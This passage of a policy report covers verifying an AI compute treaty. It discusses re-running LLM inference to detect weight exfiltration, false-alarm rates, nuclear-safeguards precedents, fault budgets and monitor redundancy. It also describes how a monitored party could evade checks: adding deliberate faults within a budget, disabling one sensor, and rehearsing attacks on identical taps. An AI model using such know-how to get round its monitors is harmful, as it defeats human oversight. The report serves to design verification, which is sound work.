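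GPUs add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change with the GPU model, the software, and the number of requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave a large language model the same input 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the word it scored highest, with no deliberate randomness.

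Language models write one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every candidate token a score ℓ. The software then adds a random number *g*, multiplied by a setting *T* that controls how random the text is, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest ℓ + *T* × *g*

The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which a program can regenerate the same sequence. An inspector who knows the seed can therefore reproduce *g* exactly, so only the scores can differ, and only slightly. A rounding difference of 0.0003 can reverse the order of two tokens with totals of 7.3012 and 7.3010, but not of two with totals of 7.3 and 5.1.

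One changed token would change everything the model wrote after it, so checkers feed in the reply as the operator recorded it and ask at each position which token the trusted computer would have chosen next. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They score each mismatch by the gap between the two tokens' totals, so a near tie counts for little.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured the same effect on 250 honest replies from each of four models.

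| Model | Tokens that did not match | Replies with at least one mismatch | Average mismatches per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

A rule that treated any mismatch as a violation would therefore wrongly flag 41% to 87% of an honest operator's replies. The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny numerical change might send a token to a different part, which could explain their higher mismatch rates, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they tested only four models. They also found that mismatches were concentrated where the totals nearly tied. Where the totals were closest, roughly 10% to 40% of tokens failed to match, compared with fewer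 than 0.1% where the gap was widest.

### How often re-running raises a false alarm

The published false-positive rates are hard to compare, and researchers chose some of them rather than measuring them. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, set their threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it would flag 1% of honest batches of tokens, and then measured how well it caught wrongly configured models.

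Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that about 0.1% of honest tokens from one model received the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens occurred independently, about 39% of 500-token replies would contain at least one. The full method reduces the problem by also checking whether the model ranked the token highly. Its false-positive rate is given as below 10⁻² (one in 100) in the abstract but as 10⁻² per cent (one in 10,000) in the body. If the rate applies to single tokens, one in 100 would produce a false alarm in almost every 500-token reply, and one in 10,000 would produce one in about 5% of them.

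The false alarm rate depends heavily on how the inspectorate combines the evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues left that choice to the system's operator. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classed as dangerous. For every model, at least 98% of sequences of 250 honest replies ended in a false alarm.

Their own method accumulates evidence across replies. It first measures how often honest replies contain a mismatch of a given size, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate. Suppose the estimate is 10%. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by 3.7 if the reply contains such a mismatch and by 0.7 if it does not. For an honest operator the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If mismatches become more common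 than that, the average multiplier rises above 1. (The multipliers are illustrative. The actual method adjusts them as it goes and averages seven versions with different mismatch sizes.)

The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest operator has at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for an unlucky initial measurement brings the limit to 1%. In the experiment, the method raised no false alarms in 1,000 sequences for any model. These sequences were resampled from recorded replies, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials, but the 1% limit is mathematically proven.

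The proof assumes that the prompts, the model and the equipment stay the same as during the initial measurement, but all three change in a real data centre. Karvonen and colleagues found that allowing for different types of GPU widened the range of honest results for one model, which made the smallest deviations harder to detect. They excluded one honest software package from the comparison because its results differed from the reference about as much as those of a model that stored its working data at lower precision. An honest operator using that package would therefore have appeared to be using lower precision.

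The alternative is to make re-runs match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026), by a vendor of such a system, describes inference that gives identical results for every honest re-run with the same settings, so checking only requires testing for equality. *LLM-42* (2026) achieves this by generating text normally, checking it, and redoing any part that does not match. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences, with an error limit for each type of operation, and notes that eliminating them reduces speed and takes significant engineering work. A treaty might require exact repeatability only for the sampled work, but the operator would still need to record enough detail to repeat any of its work, because it would not know in advance which parts the inspectorate would pick.

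### Faulty chips and disks

Even when computations are exactly repeatable, mismatches still have one innocent cause. Chips occasionally compute wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Little is known about its patterns in real data-centre GPUs, so *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) studied it by injecting faults into a simulated one. These faults may also be serious for the operator. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes defective chips that disturb training without triggering any failure, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that the events are fairly rare but that a single one can disrupt a training run.

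*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's finding that silent corruption affects about one machine in 1,000, with an event expected every one to two weeks in a large training run. If the illustrative site had eight GPUs in each server, about 12 of its 12,500 servers would occasionally give wrong answers, and the operator might not know which. An inspector who re-ran those servers' work would find results that the declared computation could not have produced.

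Disks have a similar problem, which matters for the network tap because the monitored state must store the original data behind each hash. The same paper cites a six-month study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which 128 megabytes of the roughly 97 petabytes written were permanently corrupted. If the inspectorate made 3,200 random challenges a day and each hash covered 1,500 bytes, accidental corruption at CERN's rate would cause at most about two failed challenges a year. This is reassuring, but the CERN data date from 2007. A later study of 1.53 million disk drives found large differences between types of drive, and the storage controllers missed about 30,000 of more than 400,000 mismatches.

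### Ordinary events that look suspicious

Operators routinely restart and replace equipment. At the failure rates above, the site's 100,000 GPUs would have roughly 50 to 60 failures a day. Most need only a restart or a reset, but some require a technician to open a server and carry a chip out past the cameras. On Delta, there were eight cases in 146 days of an H100 failing to swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one. At that rate, the site would have about nine such cases a day. Delta's staff replaced only GPUs that failed in this way repeatedly, so there would be fewer replacements than that, but probably still enough to keep an inspector busy matching serial numbers.

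While a server is out of use, its chips do no declared work. Cui and colleagues measured availability of 99.3% to 99.4% per server, which would leave 600 to 700 of the site's GPUs out of service at any time. One repair took 19 hours. Operators also keep spares. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large job would need about 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time, and Lablup's cluster held back three of its 63 servers, also about 5%. At the site, 5% would be 5,000 GPUs without a regular job. An inspectorate that compares declared work with what the chips could have done has to account for both the GPUs out of service and the spares.

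Slow equipment creates the opposite discrepancy by keeping chips busy for longer than the declared work should take. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large training jobs had a slow component. On average, these jobs finished about 35% late. The extra chip time would look like undeclared work.

Electrical current sensors would also detect interruptions. Training keeps thousands of GPUs in step, so if one fails, the whole job usually stops and the current should fall across the cluster. Software on Lablup's cluster restarted failed jobs automatically, typically after 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 series of restarts, and only four of the series succeeded. On a current sensor, that would look like a heavy load repeatedly switching on and off. Inspectors would need to know what a normal interruption looks like, but Baker and colleagues list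 predicting the power use of a declared workload as an open research problem.

Software updates can cause false alarms because they change a data centre's normal behaviour. During the Solar Open project on Lablup's cluster, fixing one mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster. A current sensor calibrated to the old pattern might flag the new one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a change in the software that serves a model may mean recalibrating their test. Bugs can also cause false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. A re-run would have shown large, systematic differences from the declared model even though nobody was cheating.

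### Expected alarms at the illustrative site

If 100 of the site's 1,000 monitors were current sensors with the same false-alarm rate as Kimpson's (one in 8.8 hours), they would raise about 270 false alarms a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true figure could easily be 40 times lower or five times higher. Even at the lower rate, there would be about seven false alarms a day, compared with one monitor breaking down every 1.8 days. The estimate also assumes that a sensor covering many GPUs would do as well as one covering a single GPU.

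Re-running batches to check them would add false alarms in proportion to the number of checks. With 1,000 checks a day and a 1% false-positive rate, the inspectorate would get ten false alarms a day. At a rate of 0.01%, it would get one every ten days.

The number of alarms also depends on how they are counted. One faulty GPU on Delta reported the same memory error for 17 days, producing more than a million duplicate log entries. Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from the same GPU if they came within five seconds of each other. An inspectorate would need a similar rule, or it could count one broken device as a million anomalies.

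False alarms would also arrive unevenly. If the operator installed an update that made the reference recordings for all 100 current sensors out of date, every sensor might raise an alarm that afternoon. This would barely change the yearly average, but the inspectorate would have to explain 100 simultaneous alarms, and a site-wide switch to forbidden work could produce much the same pattern.

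## How many false alarms can a treaty tolerate?

An inspectorate can reduce false alarms by setting its monitors to react only to larger deviations, but it will then miss more violations. Nuclear inspectors have had to strike this balance since the 1970s, and their numbers are a useful starting point. However, they chose those numbers for tests that run about once a year, while an AI data centre might have a thousand monitors running all day, so the numbers need to be converted first.

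### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the inspectorate estimates each month how much of the illustrative site's computing its declared work does not account for. At an honest site the true amount is zero, but the estimate has some error. Assume that these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of 1% of the site's capacity. The estimate for an honest site then falls between −1% and +1% in about two thirds of months, and occasionally exceeds 2% by chance.

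An operator who secretly uses 3,000 of the 100,000 chips raises the estimate by three percentage points. But the errors are as large as before, so in some months the estimate will be only 1.5%, which can also happen at an honest site. The inspectorate has to set its alarm threshold somewhere in this overlap.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm at an honest site | Chance if the site hides 3,000 chips | Chance if the site hides 1,000 chips |
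|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 98% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 7% | 93% | 31% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 50% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% raises the probability of detecting 3,000 hidden chips from 50% to 84%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from about one every 740 months to one every 44 months. No threshold works well for detecting 1,000 hidden chips, because a violation of that size is no bigger than the usual error.

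Only better evidence improves both columns at once. If the errors were half as large, a threshold of 1.5% would catch 3,000 hidden chips 99.9% of the time and raise a false alarm in only 0.1% of honest months. Making the measurement more precise is therefore often more productive than arguing about where to put the threshold.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes the same kind of test for missing nuclear material, with thresholds typically two or three standard deviations from zero.

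### The numbers nuclear inspectors chose

In 1977 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts, gave the IAEA numerical goals. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group had identified four quantities that needed a number: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group offered the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

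*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the IAEA's goals as a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. The IAEA's threshold amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kg for plutonium, roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

Critics have objected that these goals let 5 to 10% of diversions go unnoticed. The IAEA accepts lower detection probabilities in some cases. Its 2001 glossary lists 90% as "high" and 20% as "low", and the 2022 edition includes a middle level of 50%. Inspectors can accept a low level where the material is less dangerous or where they have other evidence, and a compute treaty could do the same for a hall of older chips, for example.

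The false-alarm goal has become stricter over time, at least on paper. The 2001 glossary gives 5% or less as the usual value, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example. Both editions justify a low rate as a way to limit the number of discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. So the limit comes mainly from the inspectors' workload, not from a principle about how often a state may be wrongly suspected.

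### What happened at large plants

The goals proved hard to meet at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Inspectors there calculate a balance for each period by adding the plutonium that came in to the amount present at the start, subtracting what went out, and comparing the result with what is left. The difference, called the *material unaccounted for*, is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and powder sticks in cracks and pipes.

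A big plant handles so much plutonium that small percentage errors add up to many bombs' worth. For a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, Kuperman and colleagues put the smallest loss the balance could be expected to reveal at 246 kg of plutonium, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

A short calculation reproduces the figure. The fuel contains a little under 1% plutonium, so about 7.5 tonnes pass through the plant in a year, and a 1% error gives a standard deviation of 75 kg. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For a detection probability of 95%, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is 3.29 × 75 kg, or about 246 kg.

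The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet the original goal at such plants and adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on what its measurements could detect. Kuperman and colleagues call this lowering the standard until existing safeguards could satisfy it. The criticism is fair, but the IAEA kept the 95% detection probability and the 5% false-alarm probability and changed the size of the loss to which they applied.

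Keeping the loss to be detected at 8 kg would have made either the detection probability or the false-alarm probability much worse. With a standard deviation of 75 kg and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the test would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise an alarm when nothing was missing. To detect that loss 95% of the time, inspectors would have to set the threshold so low that 94% of years without a loss would end in an alarm. Clearing an alarm can mean dismantling and cleaning the equipment to find the missing powder.

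A compute treaty could have the same problem without anyone noticing it in the text. A standard of "95% detection with 5% false alarms" means little until the parties specify the number of chips and the length of time. At the illustrative site, a 1% error amounts to 1,000 chips.

Checking more often makes some violations easier to detect. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT proposed that plants draw up their balance every week. If the error shrinks in proportion to the material handled, a week's error is about 1.4 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg stands out, though someone who took 150 grams a week would still go undetected. But 52 tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would raise two or three false alarms a year at a plant where nothing was taken. To hold the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each weekly test could have a false-alarm probability of only about 0.1%. Weekly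 checks also face a practical obstacle, since a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

The same conversion matters far more for monitors that test continuously. A false-alarm probability of 5% may be tolerable for a test that runs once a year, but a test that runs every hour would produce an average of 438 false alarms a year from a single device.

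### What one alarm is worth

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 1% of sites cheat, and a test has a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm probability of 5%. Out of 10,000 sites, 100 cheat, and 90 of those raise an alarm. Of the 9,900 honest sites, 495 also raise an alarm. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, come from sites that cheat.

This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is:

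chance of cheating given an alarm = (*c* × *d*) / (*c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

Here *c* is the share of sites that cheat, *d* is the detection probability and *f* is the false-alarm probability. Many people would wrongly guess 90% or 95% for the answer because those numbers describe the test, and a government under pressure to react might make the same mistake.

Suppose the inspectorate applies a second, equally accurate test to the 585 sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It raises an alarm at 81 of the 90 cheaters and at about 25 of the 495 honest sites. About 77% of the sites that fail both tests are cheating, but the two tests together catch only 81% of cheaters, compared with 90% for the first test alone. The same arithmetic applies to rules that require several monitors to agree before anyone acts.

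A second test helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. If a software update has set off one current sensor, a second one will repeat the false alarm. Re-running the declared work or visiting the site would be a better second test.

The result also depends heavily on how common cheating is, and nobody knows that.

| Share of sites that cheat | Chance that a site is cheating after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
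|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |

Two governments with the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an error. One that expects almost everyone to comply would dismiss a single alarm, while one that expects a tenth of sites to cheat would think the alarm twice as likely to be real as false. Better monitors narrow the disagreement, but it would take several independent pieces of evidence before the governments' starting assumptions stopped mattering.

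In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Only about one in 1,000 sites with no alarm is cheating.

### Where the strict limit belongs

Suppose that each of the illustrative site's 1,000 monitors has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. The site then averages one false alarm a day, or about 365 a year, and has three or more on about 29 days a year. If one real violation also occurred each year, with a 90% chance of raising an alarm, about one alarm in 400 would be real.

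The assumed rate of 0.1% is demanding. Kimpson's current sensor had a daily rate about 2,700 times higher. Even if its true rate is 40 times lower than that, the sensor would need to improve by a factor of almost 70 to reach 0.1%.

Inspectors would first compare a device's alarm with the maintenance log, the other monitors and the operator's records, which would probably explain most alarms. The rest would go to the monitored state for a joint investigation. Only alarms that remained unexplained after that would reach ministers or the treaty's governing body as allegations.

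The IAEA works in a similar way. It first treats an inconsistency in the records as a "discrepancy", which the operator may be able to explain. If the discrepancy involves at least one significant quantity, it becomes a possible "anomaly", a word the agency uses more narrowly than this report does. Signs of tampering with a seal count as a possible anomaly regardless of the quantity involved.

The next table shows how many false alarms remain after each of these steps, assuming that technical review explains 98% of them, joint investigation explains 99% of the rest, and each step dismisses 5% of real violations as false alarms.

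| Level | False alarms a year at one site | At 50 such sites | Chance that a real violation gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 365 | 18,250 | 90% |
| After technical review | About 7 | 365 | 86% |
| Political level | 0.07 (one in 14 years) | Between 3 and 4 | 81% |

The strict limit on false alarms should apply to political allegations. A reviewer can dismiss a harmless device alarm in minutes, but a false allegation between rival powers could end the treaty. Devices should be fairly sensitive, because if a device's threshold is too high to detect a violation, later steps have nothing to examine. An allegation should require a lot of evidence.

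The limit on false allegations should also apply to the treaty as a whole. One in 14 years may be tolerable at a single site, but at that rate 50 sites would produce three or four a year. If the parties could tolerate only one a decade across all 50, the review steps that follow a device's alarm would have to screen out all but one of about 180,000 false alarms. No single review could plausibly do that, so the steps have to draw on different kinds of evidence.

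A serious objection to relying so heavily on review is that each step gives the monitored state another chance to explain away a real violation, and a reviewer under political pressure another chance to accept the explanation. The table's 5% loss per step may therefore be optimistic. One safeguard is to keep every explained alarm on file so that recurring explanations stand out. Similarly, when the IAEA evaluates material balances, it looks at trends and the cumulative total of unaccounted material as well as each year's figure, because small losses that look like measurement error individually may not when added up.

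At the device level, the practical limit is the number of alarms the reviewers can examine properly. If each alarm takes two people an hour, 365 alarms a year would take up less than half of one full-time job. At Kimpson's rate, alarms from the site's 100 current sensors alone would occupy nearly 70 people every day.

### What too many alarms do to people

A break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, suggests that overloaded reviewers may also start to treat alarms differently.

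On 28 July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the building that holds the uranium. The alarm system worked, and according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the guards knew immediately that a number of alarms had gone off around the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although the camera showed them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the protesters only when they approached his vehicle to surrender.

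It is less clear how much of this came from false alarms. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the US watchdog group POGO, directly attributes the guards' ignoring the alarms to routine false alarms and broken cameras. The Inspector General's inquiry was more careful. It found failures in maintenance, communication, contracts and oversight, and cited one senior official's view that false alarms, together with too much reliance on stopgap measures for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency". It did not quantify the false alarms.

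The DOE Office of Inspector General's follow-up audit, *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), covers a new alarm system that the site began to introduce around the end of 2011. The project cost more than $50 million, but the site kept its old sensors and wiring cabinets to save money. The new system was more sensitive, and false and nuisance alarms (those with a harmless cause) rose by nearly 25%. Between May 2012 and July 2014, they made up on average more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled each month. Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made them less efficient, and the auditors warned of low morale and complacency.

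In effect, Y-12 lowered its alarm threshold without improving its measurements. The 2012 inquiry also noted that a fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters came in had been out of service for about six months. Guards can check an alarm much more easily by camera than by sending someone out, so the outage took away a quick second test. Officers often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it.

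The comparison with a treaty has limits. Y-12's guards had minutes to react, whereas an inspectorate's reviewers could take days and use software to sort the alarms first. However, most of the alarms at Y-12 were not false, while more than 99% would be at the illustrative site. A reviewer there who had closed 300 harmless alarms in a row would reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

One way to test whether reviewers still pay attention is to plant known violations in their queue and count how many they catch. Testing at Y-12 was inadequate because staff only checked that security equipment was sending a signal. A feature that would probably have revealed the protesters at once was not working, and nobody knew for how long.

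### A budget for faults

If some false alarms are unavoidable, the parties can agree in advance how many they will treat as normal. Cankaya's failure budget sets this number for the computers that check the evidence, because an inspectorate could deliberately cause faults in them to leak secrets, one bit per fault.

If the treaty allowed ten faults a year, the leak would be about ten bits by Cankaya's count. A large model's weights contain trillions of bits, so nobody could steal a model this way, but ten bits could answer ten yes-or-no questions about a secret project. The true capacity is somewhat higher, because the inspectorate could also choose which check to spoil. Choosing one of 1,000 daily checks conveys about ten bits by itself.

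The same idea can protect an honest state from suspicion over ordinary faults. The illustrative site would have about seven false alarms a year that technical review could not explain. An honest site would exceed a budget of seven in nearly half of all years, but would exceed a budget of 14 only about once in 120 years. These figures assume that the alarms are independent, so the parties would have to count all the alarms from one faulty software update as a single event.

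Under a generous budget, an operator who expects seven innocent anomalies but is allowed 14 can add a few deliberate ones. Operators should therefore have to explain every anomaly, though anomalies within the budget should not in themselves count as evidence of bad faith. The budget must be based on trials at working sites. Separate budgets for different kinds of monitor would stop an operator from using the unused allowance for camera faults to cover faults in network taps. Judging whether a run of outages is too long to be chance requires its own statistical test.

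The monitored state wants the allowance for faults to be small where they leak its secrets, but large where they might bring accusations. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be both monitored and monitoring, so both would have a reason to look for a number that is fair in either role.

### The test-ban quotas

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar number while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a tremor that nobody could identify was a possible violation, much like an unexplained alarm in a data centre. On-site inspections could resolve some of these cases, but they also gave the inspecting side a chance to spy.

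The two governments therefore bargained over a yearly quota of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 Khrushchev had proposed three a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. The quota was not the only obstacle, since the parties also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

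Suppose there are 50 unidentified tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit. Three inspections would then have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 28% and 55%. Real inspectors would do better by going first to the most suspicious tremors. Even so, seven inspections would have left plenty of doubt, so the dispute was over how much doubt to accept.

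Better seismographs could have closed much of the gap. If they had identified half of those 50 tremors as earthquakes, three inspections would have had a 12% chance of finding the single test, almost as good as seven inspections among 50. The same holds for a data centre that leaves seven anomalies a year unexplained under a quota of three visits. Negotiators could spend months raising the quota to six, or engineers could halve the number of anomalies. The monitored state would probably find the second easier to accept, because it would not have to let more foreign inspectors into the building.

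Technical progress alone would not settle the matter. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban used real uncertainty about how well a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The answer depended on geology, construction and whatever other traces the test left. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out the treaty, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not determine which standard to use.

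Daley expects the same dispute over compute, with arguments about how large a hidden training run the monitors must detect, how reliably and how fast. More monitoring does not necessarily reduce the dispute. Data about outages and chip availability can reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, so a state may restrict access. This creates more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access.

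Daley proposes testing the monitors jointly before governments commit to positions. The tests would use agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty where secrecy allows. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long and suggests short cycles of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Measured false-alarm rates would be among the most useful results, because any quota or failure budget set without them is a guess.

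## How much redundancy is enough, and of what kind?

A spare monitor can keep working when another breaks and can confirm or contradict an alarm. Spares also cost money and add foreign hardware to the data centre. They help much less if a single event can disable all of them, and many events can do that when the monitored state runs the data centre.

### What copies buy

An inspectorate using *two-of-three voting* might put three identical network taps on one cable and accept whatever at least two of them report. The third tap is needed because, with only two, the inspectorate would notice a disagreement but could not tell which tap was wrong.

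Let *p* be the fraction of time that each tap is dark. The vote fails if exactly two taps are dark, which can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, with probability *p*³. Together that gives

chance that the vote fails = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A monitor that breaks every five years and takes 18 days to replace is out of service about 1% of the time. For *p* = 1%, the formula gives 0.03%, so the cable goes unmonitored for 2.6 hours a year instead of 88.

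The formula holds only if the taps fail independently. If a tenth of each tap's outages come from events that disable all three at once, such as a power cut, those events alone leave the cable unwatched 0.1% of the time. Each tap's remaining outages, 0.9% of the time, are still independent and add 3 × 0.009², or about 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for fully independent taps, and shared events account for four fifths of it.

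| Share of outages that strike every copy | One tap | Three taps, two must work | Five taps, three must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 1% | 0.31% | 0.30% |

In the 10% row, going from three taps to five reduces the unwatched time from 0.12% to 0.10%. Keeping three taps and halving the shared causes of failure reduces it to 0.08%. So after the third tap, and arguably after the second, money is better spent on making the taps less alike than on adding more.

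Shared outages are also worse than independent ones for the same amount of downtime. A site-wide power cut leaves every cable unwatched at once, which is far more useful to a cheater than independent failures that leave one cable unwatched on Monday and another on Thursday.

### Voting on alarms

The inspectorate also needs a rule for combining several monitors' alerts into one alarm. The next table uses the earlier test (90% detection probability, 5% false-alarm probability) and assumes that three monitors err independently.

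| Rule | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three alarms | 14% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must alarm | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three must alarm | 0.01% | 73% |

Sounding the alarm when any one of three monitors does catches nearly every violation but almost triples the false alarms compared with a single monitor. Requiring all three to agree practically eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of violations. Two-of-three voting catches more violations than a single monitor and raises fewer false alarms, which is why engineers like it.

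Shared causes undermine this too. If a tenth of false alarms have a cause that affects all three monitors, such as a software update, the "all must alarm" rule has a false-alarm probability of about 0.5%, roughly 40 times the figure in the table. The probability for two-of-three voting rises to 1.1%, which is still good.

Losing one monitor also changes how well a vote works. If the rule still requires two alarms from the remaining two monitors, the detection probability drops from 97% to 81%, so a state that breaks one sensor makes its violation about seven times as likely to go undetected. If either remaining monitor can raise the alarm, detection rises to 99%, but the false-alarm probability reaches almost 10%. The parties would be wise to agree in advance that either monitor can raise the alarm, and to accept some extra work for reviewers while the sensor is down.

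Voting only makes sense among monitors that would all react to the same violation. Suppose an operator trains a forbidden model and keeps it inside the building. A current sensor might detect the training, but taps on the outside cables would pick up little because almost no data crosses them. If the inspectorate required a current sensor and a tap to agree, it would discard the only alarm.

### One building and one host

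The assumed 10% share of common-cause failures may be too low for a data centre. The monitors share the host's power supply and one network connection. A fire, flood or cooling failure affects everything in the building, as does an order that keeps technicians out. If all the cameras run the same software version, they share its bugs. The neutron fault in the IAEA's digital cameras was also shared, because every unit contained the same vulnerable electronics.

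Monitoring equipment can itself introduce shared causes of failure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides on safeguards equipment, describes a surveillance system in which up to 16 cameras feed one control and recording unit in a single cabinet. A fault in that cabinet could end coverage from all of them. The slides also describe cameras that take a picture only when a seal or a radiation detector triggers them, which spares reviewers thousands of empty frames. But if the seal that triggers a camera stops working, the camera stops recording too, so it can't serve as a backup for the seal.

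Nuclear power plants have faced the same problem in their control systems. *IEC 62340*, from In Compliance Magazine, summarises an international standard for the systems that perform the most important safety functions. Strictly following general safety principles makes common-cause failure less likely, but the standard still requires independent systems to overcome it.

Using different equipment to keep sensors independent makes them harder to maintain. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, has been installing the same data-acquisition system at most of its manually operated radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material. CTBTO reports that these stations are easier to maintain and deliver more data. An inspectorate that buys everything from one supplier may well have fewer failures,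 but more of them will affect many sensors at once.

Unlike anyone in a power plant, a monitored state might want the sensors to fail from a common cause. Cankaya points out that a state can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work reliably. An attack that defeats one of three identical taps should defeat the others. If the taps differ, the attacker has to defeat all of them at the same moment, on every attempt.

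### Two kinds of monitor on every path

The IAEA calls seals and similar barriers *containment* and cameras *surveillance*, together abbreviated C/S. In its 2001 glossary, *single C/S* means that at least one device covers each plausible path by which someone could divert material. The agency may back up that device with a similar one to protect against an ordinary breakdown. *Dual C/S* requires two devices on every path that are "functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance.

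Inspectors normally use dual C/S where the material would be hard to measure again. A second, independent device gives them more confidence in the result and lets them re-verify less often. A comparable case in a data centre is a cage of 400 chips whose serial numbers take a day to check.

The IAEA calls a dual containment and surveillance (C/S) result "acceptable" only if both devices worked as specified, their data confirm the operator's declarations, and there is no sign of tampering. A broken seal or an interruption in the plant's lighting can make the result "not acceptable", and inspectors must then carry out the follow-up actions specified for that plant. A result may also be "inconclusive", for instance because of normal work that the operator declared in advance. None of these results is an accusation against the state. According to the IAEA's glossary, a C/S anomaly does not by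 itself indicate that material is missing, and inspectors finally resolve it by verifying the material.

Read literally, this means dual C/S produces more unsatisfactory results than single C/S, because a failure of either device counts. If each device is down 1% of the time, independently of the other, at least one is down about 2% of the time. The agency has more confidence when both work but must investigate when one does not. An AI treaty could adopt the same verdicts but distinguish losing one device, which leaves the inspectorate without a backup, from losing both, which leaves a gap in monitoring.

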